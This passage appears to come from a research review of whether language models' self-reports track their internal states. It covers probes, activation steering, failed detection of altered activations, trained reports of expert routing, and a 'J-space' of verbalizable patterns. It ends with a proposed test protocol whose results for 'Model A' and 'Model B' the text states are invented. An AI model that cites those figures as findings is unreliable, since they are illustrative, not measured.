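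To test for causation, Martorell and Bianchi added each probe's direction to Llama's activations at strengths ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. All four ratings moved the expected way. Over the full range, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus changed by 1.5 to 3.2 points, and ratings of impulsivity changed by less. The focus rating changed the most, even though it had the weakest correlation with its probe. A state can therefore strongly affect a rating when researchers change the state a lot, yet explain little of how the rating varies in ordinary conversation.

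As in Lindsey's "love" example, this causal link doesn't require the model to monitor itself. Adding a direction that came from cheerful answers may simply make a high number more likely after a question about happiness.

Specificity was the weakest of the three findings. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with the probes for the other states as well as its own. They also asked the model to rate how happy the user seemed, to see whether ratings of its own state were different. The ratings were not very specific to the states they named. A model's rating of its happiness may therefore carry information about its activations, but not mainly about happiness and perhaps not mainly about the model itself.

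### Asking can change the state

In the revised study, Martorell and Bianchi also tested whether the rating question changes the state it is meant to measure. After the same conversation, they read the probe at the start of the model's reply to either the rating question or the user's next ordinary message.

The rating question shifted the probe score by about 3.1 times its usual standard deviation. For a typical model and state, the scores also varied only a fifth as much across conversations after the rating question as after an ordinary message. The ratings tracked the model's state after the question, so they are a poor guide to its state beforehand.

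Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma forms the basis of its confidence rating while it answers, before it needs to report the rating. A happiness rating may also reflect an internal state, but one that asking for the rating helped to create.

Researchers who study human perception have a related problem, because brain activity during a report reflects both what a person perceives and the act of reporting it. No-report paradigms avoid this by measuring perception without asking about it, for example by inferring what someone sees from their eye movements.

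Ferrara modeled one part of *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* on these paradigms. The models reflected on a task without any hint that their activations might have changed, so they had to mention any disturbance unprompted. The 1,344 trials produced no usable comparison, which Ferrara attributes to the design of the test rather than to the models. The software stored the normal and altered reflections in a way that kept the planned analysis from pairing them. The models also mostly discussed the test question instead of their own processing, and a keyword search flagged normal reflections as often as altered ones.

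Even a working version would have depended on what the models wrote. Applying a probe before asking the model any questions is closer to the human method because it doesn't require the model to write anything, but the result can only be as accurate as the probe.

### When the probe is the only standard

A happiness rating and a happiness probe would agree even if both measured only how cheerful the conversation was, so their agreement alone doesn't confirm either one. Martorell and Bianchi rely on this agreement in both directions, using the probe to validate the rating and suggesting that the rating provides independent support for the probe.

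Disagreement between the ratings and the probe is just as hard to interpret. In the first study, the wellbeing ratings rose during the conversations while the probe score stayed flat. Martorell and Bianchi suggest that the ratings may reflect something the probe doesn't detect. The ratings could equally have risen for reasons unrelated to wellbeing, and the study had no third measure to help decide between these explanations.

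Adding the probe's direction to the activations doesn't remove this circularity. It can show that a pattern affects the rating, but the only reason to call the pattern happiness is that researchers chose happy and sad examples to find it. Geiping (2026) similarly argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that a probe is itself an interpretation that researchers fit to data, and that they have no objective signal to fit it to for pleasant or unpleasant states.

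One solution is to study states that the experimenters produce themselves. Another is to ask the model about quantities defined by its computation, such as which of its components processed a word.

### Known changes that models don't report

Ferrara produced the states directly by altering activations, usually at layer 16, in eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters as they worked on ordinary test questions. The models then reported whether anything in their computation had changed. Sham trials used the same questions but left the activations unaltered.

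Ferrara added two further controls. The first used random alterations to test whether a model's self-reports responded to a particular change or to any disruption. The second gave an unaltered copy of the model only the visible text, to show how much could be inferred from it. Researchers usually make the random changes to the activations the same size as the particular change. Ferrara argues that they should instead match the effect on the model's next-token probabilities, because a random change of the same size tends to disrupt the model less. Ferrara matched the effects closely in only one model, Qwen2.5 7B.

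In two models, Ferrara also varied the dose by multiplying the activations by different factors. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and factors further from 1 cause more disturbance. If a model could still detect doses too weak to affect its output, it couldn't be relying on signs of damage in its own text.

The models' reports essentially didn't distinguish altered trials from sham ones, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs (chance is 0.5). Ferrara found no significant effect and calculated that any effect consistent with the data was less than 0.15 percentage points above chance. Because the models detected essentially nothing, the graded doses couldn't show what detection depended on.

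Two of the models failed in opposite ways. Qwen2.5 7B almost always reported no change. In an early check, Mistral 7B reported a change on 95 percent of altered trials, but also on 90 percent of sham trials. Their thresholds for reporting a change were very different, but neither model was usefully sensitive to whether a trial was altered or sham.

The activations did contain information about the alteration. Probes at the altered layer detected it with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 percent in Mistral, well above the accuracy with shuffled labels. Probes at later layers classified all 48 test examples correctly. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report alterations, and this copy correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

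That conclusion fits the results, but the fine-tuned copy had a different task. It learned to detect random patterns that replaced the activations of the first three tokens, whereas the graded doses scaled existing activations. Its success shows that Ferrara's method can register an accurate report, but it doesn't show that every alteration in the study was equally easy to report.

The alterations also had no conceptual content. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns much less often than injected concepts, so failing to report a scaled activation doesn't mean a model would miss an injected thought. Ferrara asked the models which layer had changed but let them say they couldn't name one, which they did on 967 of 1,184 altered trials. Forcing them to choose a layer might have revealed information they didn't report.

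Qwen's confidence was more informative than its answers. It answered "no change" on every usable trial in the eight-model comparison, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Because Ferrara controlled the alteration, this difference is evidence that the alteration affected Qwen's reported confidence and was not just correlated with it. But the AUROC was the largest of eight such estimates, and the result needs replication.

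The reports showed little sign of being specific to the targeted change. Several models reported changes more often after random alterations than after the intended ones. Phi-4 reported a change on 58 percent of trials with random alterations and 30 percent with intended ones. Its random alterations weren't matched for impact, but the pattern suggests that some models' reports respond to disruption in general.

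### Training models to report how they compute

Proprioception is the human sense of where one's body parts are. Geiping uses the word for a model's ability to report neutral facts about its own computation that someone with full access to the model can check. The main model studied, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, is a mixture-of-experts model. At most of its layers, a router sends each token to 4 of 32 small subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trained the model to answer questions such as which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat".

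Checking these answers doesn't require a probe, because the correct ones are part of the model's computation. Geiping's software read them from the same run of the model that it used for training. Training changes the routing, so if the software had stored the answers in advance, some would have become false, and the model could have learned to predict them only from clues in the text.

Geiping compared the trained model with a lookup table, which gave the most common training answer for the same word, layer and type of question. The table acts as an outside observer who knows the word but can't see the activations. The results below come from models trained on groups of related questions:

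| What the model reported | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model where the table was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top expert for a token | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% | 44.7% |
| Its most likely next token other than the one that followed | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Entropy of its next-token probabilities | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
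| Layer at which its prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% | 34.0% |

The model learned to give some of these reports well but hardly learned to report the routing share. When reporting the layer at which its prediction settled, it was only slightly more accurate than the table, but it was right on a third of the questions that the table got wrong, so the two must have used partly different information.

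These reports are also more specific than a happiness rating, because a general shift in tone can't produce the correct expert number for a particular word at a particular layer. However, routing depends on the surrounding text as well as the word, so a classifier that read the whole passage would be a stronger baseline than the lookup table.

The evidence that internal states cause the reports is mixed. When training changed a model's internal states, its reports mostly matched the new states rather than the old ones. Geiping also found natural cases in which the routing changed but the text didn't. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences between two ways of running the model can determine which one is selected. The model usually named one of the two, but could only guess which had been selected. Geiping's definition requires the report to change with natural changes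 like these, and the models met that requirement only in part.

In another test, Geiping changed the routing. The reports were still more accurate than chance for some changes, but not when a randomly chosen expert replaced the top one. This test is hard to interpret because altered routing can damage the computation the model needs to answer the question.

The results make part of Perez and Long's plan look more practical, since models can learn to report at least some checkable facts about their processing. The trained models also claimed human attributes, such as having a body, less often, but this doesn't show that their reports of feelings would be more accurate.

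### Which states a report could cover

Without special training, models may be able to report only a small part of their processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present evidence that Claude has a set of word-linked activation patterns that it can report and use flexibly, while most of its other activity is less accessible. They compare these patterns to the global workspace, a proposed brain system that makes selected information available for speech and reasoning, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In a commentary on this research, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache place the patterns in a band of intermediate layers.

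They found the patterns by calculating how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. For activations h, they then calculated:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the model's own conversion from final activations to word scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activations would tend to make the model say at some point, even if it isn't about to say them. Combinations of a few of these word patterns, typically no more than 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations.

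When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, "soccer" appeared in this list just before it answered. After the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In a larger set of such tests, the substituted item was among Claude's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more for reports than other activity related to the same concept. They built concept vectors as Lindsey had done and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the top five answers on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the outside part, with a change of the same size, did so on 5 percent. That effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

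These tests show correlation and causation, but their design favors the J-space. The method selects patterns because they make the model more likely to say certain words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some link to verbal reports inevitable. Results in which Claude doesn't just say the substituted word are more convincing. For example, when the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude answered "Beijing" when asked for the capital and "Yuan" when asked for the currency.

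Claude could also change these patterns on request. When told to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, it wrote only the sentence, but "orange" appeared in its J-space. A concept appeared there less when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to think about it, but more than when Claude was given no instruction.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test showing what such reports can leave out. Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. It said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its report depended on a real internal state, but not on the processing that determined which language it wrote.

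The question also affects which concepts a model has available to report. Claude could continue a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in its J-space, but the word did appear when the researchers asked when the events in the same passage took place. A question about happiness might likewise add a concept to the J-space, which is one possible explanation for the shift that Martorell and Bianchi measured.

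A probe may also measure activity that the model can't report. Over 90 percent of the variance of concept vectors lies outside the J-space. If this is also true of a happiness probe, a weak correlation between the probe and the rating could mean they draw on different parts of the activations. Researchers could test this by splitting the probe's direction as Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors.

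The limits of the J-space are uncertain, partly because the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Training may also extend what a model can report. For example, Geiping's models learned to name many expert numbers, which a model is unlikely to have in mind in ordinary conversation.

Reports of experience seem to depend on the J-space too. When Anthropic's researchers removed the J-space's most active contents while Claude described what it was like to be itself, the answers remained fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when Claude described another person's experience in an imagined scene, so the effect isn't specific to Claude's reports about itself.

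## One self-report tested from start to finish

Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. The model answers that one is missing, then adds, "I am not confident in that answer." Researchers could learn much about what this remark depends on by combining existing methods. The procedure below is a proposed test, and all the results for its two example models are invented.

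The task comes from Servajean and Servajean. A program can produce thousands of these sentences with known answers, and the task has the two stimuli and two responses that meta-d′ requires. The model should answer without writing out its reasoning, because it could otherwise base its self-report on signs of doubt in its own text.

### Five explanations for the remark

The remark may be a **stock phrase** that the model adds at a fixed rate, whatever the question. Some confidence ratings also vary little from question to question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), DeepSeek V4's ratings averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Across the six frontier models in the study, it was much easier to tell from a rating which model had given it than whether the answer was right.

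**Apparent difficulty.** The model may infer its confidence from how hard the question looks. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for questions about famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. For obscure subjects, ratings were higher when the model knew the fact, but that knowledge explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

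Anything unusual, such as odd wording or a disturbance in the activations, may trigger the remark. Singh and colleagues' models reported injections in response to both.

The remark may be a direct readout of an uncertainty signal in the activations, such as a weak preference for "missing" over "complete". The signal would then make the remark more likely without any further step.

**Second-order monitoring.** Some part of the model's processing may represent its own answering as unreliable, and the remark may express that representation.

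### Equally hard questions and reversed scales

The researchers first need questions of about equal difficulty, since mixing easy and hard ones inflates metacognitive scores. They could give 50,000 sentences to six other models and keep about 10,000 that exactly four of them classify correctly, half with a deletion and half without. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used a similar measure of difficulty, the share of three other models that solved a problem. Its method, which estimates confidence from a model's past attempts, was better than stated confidence at ranking right attempts above wrong ones, by 0.08 overall and by 0.05 with difficulty held constant.

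Choosing sentences based on other models' results is safer than using the tested model's own. If the researchers kept only sentences that the tested model gets right in 14 of 20 attempts, they might remove the differences in uncertainty that they want it to report.

After each answer, the model rates its confidence from 1 to 5. A finer scale would add little information, because models use few of its values. A rating of 5 means "very confident" on half the trials and "not at all confident" on the other half.

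*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) shows why the reversal matters. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which agreement sometimes indicated a trait and sometimes its opposite. A tendency to favor one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five models answered every item with the same number. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed the average answers of models built on a small base model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

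Meyer and colleagues' formulas separate the two influences without needing to know the right answer. If F is the average rating with the normal labels, R is the average with the reversed labels, and m is the middle of the scale, then:

average confidence = m + ½(F − R)

preference for high numbers = ½(F + R) − m

If F is 4.2 and R is 3.4, the average confidence is 3.4, and the model's preference for high numbers adds 0.8 to its ratings under either set of labels. A model that always answers 4 has an average confidence of 3, the neutral midpoint, and a preference of 1.

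The researchers should also reverse the question, asking "Is a 'the' missing?" on half the trials and "Is this sentence complete?" on the other half. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise on some trials and whether it was a mistake on others. Four of the 16 models tested this way had seemed reluctant to use tools mainly because they were biased toward the word "No".

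### Measuring sensitivity and moving the threshold

The researchers calculate d′ from the answers, meta-d′ from the ratings after converting the reversed ones, and metacognitive bias from average confidence. Rahnev's minimum of 100 trials would give only a rough estimate. With 10,000 trials, as in Servajean and Servajean's experiments, a model that is right 80 percent of the time makes 2,000 errors, enough for the comparisons that follow.

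Next, the researchers change how readily the model adds the remark. They could award it 3 points for adding the remark to a wrong answer and deduct 2 for adding it to a right one. Adding the remark then raises the model's expected score only if the chance of being wrong exceeds 40 percent. With a reward of 9 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 10 percent. If the researchers explain the scoring only after the model has answered, it can't affect d′, so they only need to check whether meta-d′ stays the same.

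The instructions need to be tested first. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold, it abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions at a threshold of 100 percent. Cacioli found that changing the temperature affects sensitivity as well as the criterion, so it isn't a good substitute for instructions.

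The researchers should report how large a change in meta-d′ the data can rule out, as Ferrara did for detection, because a nonsignificant difference would not show that meta-d′ had stayed the same. With 10,000 trials per payoff scheme, the difference between the two meta-d′ values would be uncertain by about ±0.16, and four times as many trials would halve that uncertainty.

### Comparing the ratings with the question

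The researchers train a question-only classifier on 8,000 of the sentences and have it predict the tested model's errors on the other 2,000, first without the model's ratings and then with them. With 400 errors among the test sentences, an AUROC2 of 0.70 would be uncertain by about ±0.03. A second classifier should also take the model's answers as input, in case the model is wrong more often when its answer is "missing".

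### Changing the signal but not the text

The next step requires access to the model's activations. It can use the method of Kumaran and colleagues, who altered Gemma's activations at the line break after its answer and ran two useful controls. In the first, they made the same alterations one token later, which had no effect on Gemma's ratings. In the second, they replaced the activations with those from another trial of similar confidence. This caused some disruption, but not the consistent shift produced by swapping activations between high- and low-confidence trials.

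The researchers have to choose the pattern carefully, because one derived from trials with high and low stated confidence might only make certain words more likely. Miao and Ungar (2026) derived a pattern this way in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, and adding more of it raised the ratings roughly in proportion. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), they also found that the directions for stated confidence and for calibration were at right angles, so changing one need not change the other.

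The researchers should therefore define uncertainty without using the model's remarks. For example, they could ask the model about each sentence again and compare the sentences where its answer stays the same with those where its answer changes. Choosing both groups from the equally hard sentences makes it less likely that the pattern represents apparent difficulty.

They then compare four conditions with 500 trials each:

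- a push towards uncertainty
- a push towards certainty
- an unrelated alteration with an equally large effect on the model's output
- a sham alteration that changes nothing

The push towards certainty is especially informative because it should make the remark more common if the remark is a response to anything unusual, but rarer if it tracks uncertainty. Another 500 trials leave the activations unchanged but add an odd, harmless sentence to the prompt.

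Each alteration should end before the model reads the request to comment on its answer because, as Ferrara points out, an alteration still active then could change how the model understands the request. Ferrara estimated that 32 items per condition would give a 95 percent interval for d′ about 1.24 wide. If the width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 500 items per condition would reduce it to about 0.31.

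### Retraining only the style of reporting

Fine-tuning can test whether these results depend on the model's habitual wording. The researchers collect 2,000 replies that the model gave under the payoffs that encourage the remark, delete the payoffs from the prompts, and replace the remark with "Treat that as a guess." They fine-tune one copy of the model on these replies and a control copy on its ordinary replies to the same sentences. The researchers then repeat the ratings and the alterations with both copies.

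Dong and colleagues used a similar method to change a criterion. They steered models towards acting more readily, then trained the original models to imitate the steered ones. In four models, this moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on the correct answers also raised sensitivity, so the replies used in a style control must include the model's own mistakes without marking them as mistakes. Even a small amount of information about the correct answers can change a model's judgments. In *Represented but misread*, adding 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to the training data improved a model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its judgments of chat messages.

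Which replies contain the new phrase also matters. Adding it at random would teach the model a stock phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds hedges to a model's answers without changing what the answers assert, which is close to what a style control needs. But each hedge depends on an estimate of the model's confidence, so the training could create the link that the researchers are testing for. The researchers can avoid both problems by using the model's own choices of when to add the remark.

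The researchers should also apply the original uncertainty pattern to the retrained copy. If the pattern only promoted the words "not confident", it shouldn't make the copy say "Treat that as a guess" more often. If the phrase doesn't become more common, the result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning could have changed the pattern. Testing the control copy would help check this.

### What each explanation predicts

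| Step | Stock phrase | Apparent difficulty | Anything unusual | Direct readout | Second-order monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | Same number | Number reverses | Number reverses | Number reverses | Number reverses |
| Meta-d′ at equal difficulty | Zero | Near zero | Near zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| New payoffs | Rate changes equally for right and wrong answers | Rate changes, meta-d′ stays near zero | Rate changes, meta-d′ stays near zero | Rate changes, meta-d′ stays above zero | Rate changes, meta-d′ stays above zero |
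| Adding ratings to the classifier | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Push towards uncertainty | No change | No change | More remarks | More remarks | More remarks |
| Push towards certainty | No change | No change | More remarks | Fewer remarks | Fewer remarks |
| Unrelated alteration | No change | No change | More remarks | No change | No change |
| Odd sentence in the prompt | No change | No change | More remarks | No change | No change |
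| New reporting style | Still uninformative | Still no better than the classifier | Still follows any disturbance | Meta-d′ and effects of pushes remain | Meta-d′ and effects of pushes remain |

Real results would be harder to interpret. For example, a model's errors might often coincide with unusual processing, which would raise meta-d′ even if the remark were only a response to unusual processing of any kind.

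**No behavioral step distinguishes direct readout from second-order monitoring, and neither does altering the uncertainty signal.** Kumaran and colleagues, however, offer evidence for what they call a second-order account, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer rather than from the signal that produced it. Altering Gemma's activations just after the answer changed its ratings, while altering them just before had no effect. A separate evaluation could also let a model notice an error it has already made.

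But such an evaluation might only measure how well an answer fits a question, which the model could do for anyone's answer. To show second-order monitoring in Singh and colleagues' sense, researchers would need evidence about the mechanism, such as a distinct circuit that takes the answering process as its input and can fail while the answers remain good.

### Two invented models

Model A passes the test and Model B fails it. Only the trial numbers are recommendations.

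| Measure | Trials | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for high numbers | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| d′ | same trials | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Meta-d′ (M-ratio) | same trials | 1.30 (0.76) | 0.60 (0.35) |
| Remark after right / wrong answers, payoffs discourage it | 10,000 | 19% / 43% | 26% / 37% |
| Remark after right / wrong answers, payoffs encourage it | 10,000 | 61% / 88% | 70% / 83% |
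| AUROC2 of ratings / classifier / both | first 10,000 again | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Remark after sham / unrelated alteration | 500 each | 36% / 37% | 41% / 44% |
| Remark after push towards uncertainty / certainty | 500 each | 68% / 14% | 43% / 42% |
| Remark after odd sentence | 500 | 38% | 42% |
| Meta-d′ after style training | 10,000 per copy | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| New phrase after sham / push towards uncertainty | 500 each | 66% / 87% | 73% / 74% |

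Both models classify about 80 percent of the sentences correctly, and both respond sensibly to the payoffs. For each model, the ideal-observer formulas give the same meta-d′ for both pairs of remark rates, so only the model's threshold has moved. Researchers who stopped here might conclude that Model B has a weaker version of Model A's ability.

The later steps count against that conclusion. The classifier predicts Model B's errors as well as Model B's own ratings do, and adding the ratings doesn't improve the prediction. The best explanation is that Model B's ratings reflect how hard a sentence looks, and that its meta-d′ is above zero because the six other models' results don't fully capture that apparent difficulty. The failed pushes are weaker evidence, since the researchers may have altered the wrong pattern. Model A's remark is grounded in the altered signal and gives a user information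 that isn't in the question.

### Open-ended questions

M-ratio isn't available for a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" The researchers could instead sort questions into bands by how many other models answer them correctly, then calculate AUROC2 within each band. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers in a band, the uncertainty would be about 0.03 in either direction. Cacioli's information measure is a useful second check. People should also review a sample of the scoring.

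The payoffs, classifier, alterations and style control work as before, with the same numbers of trials. The researchers must place each alteration after the last token of the answer, however long the answer is.

Alternatively, they could turn each question into a choice between the right answer and a plausible wrong one, so they could use d′ and meta-d′ again. Kumaran and colleagues similarly converted open-ended questions to a four-choice format. But recognizing an author's name is easier than recalling it, so a model's confidence in the two-choice version may not predict how reliable it is when it must produce the answer itself.

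### Moods

When a model rates how gloomy it feels, Meyer and colleagues' formulas still separate the average rating from a preference for high numbers, but they can't show whether the rating is accurate.

The researchers can create the state themselves, as Ferrara did with other alterations, to have a standard for checking the model's reports. They add a pattern associated with gloom in 500 conversations and use a sham alteration in 500 others with the same text. They then treat the altered conversations as signal trials and the shams as noise trials, and calculate d′ and a criterion for the model's reports of gloom. If the model also rates its confidence in each report, they can calculate meta-d′, although a precise estimate would again need about 10,000 trials.

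The researchers replace the unrelated alteration with patterns for other moods, such as boredom or excitement, and again run 500 trials for each. If these patterns produce as many reports of gloom as the gloom pattern does, the report isn't specific to gloom. The researchers also replace the classifier with an unaltered copy of the model, which reads each conversation and guesses the rating. For the style control, they teach the model another way to say that it feels gloomy.

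Naturally occurring moods need a separate test, because a model may report a strong artificial change but not the smaller changes in an ordinary conversation. The researchers could leave several hundred conversations unaltered, measure the gloom pattern before asking about mood, and check whether that measurement predicts the model's rating better than the unaltered copy's guess does.
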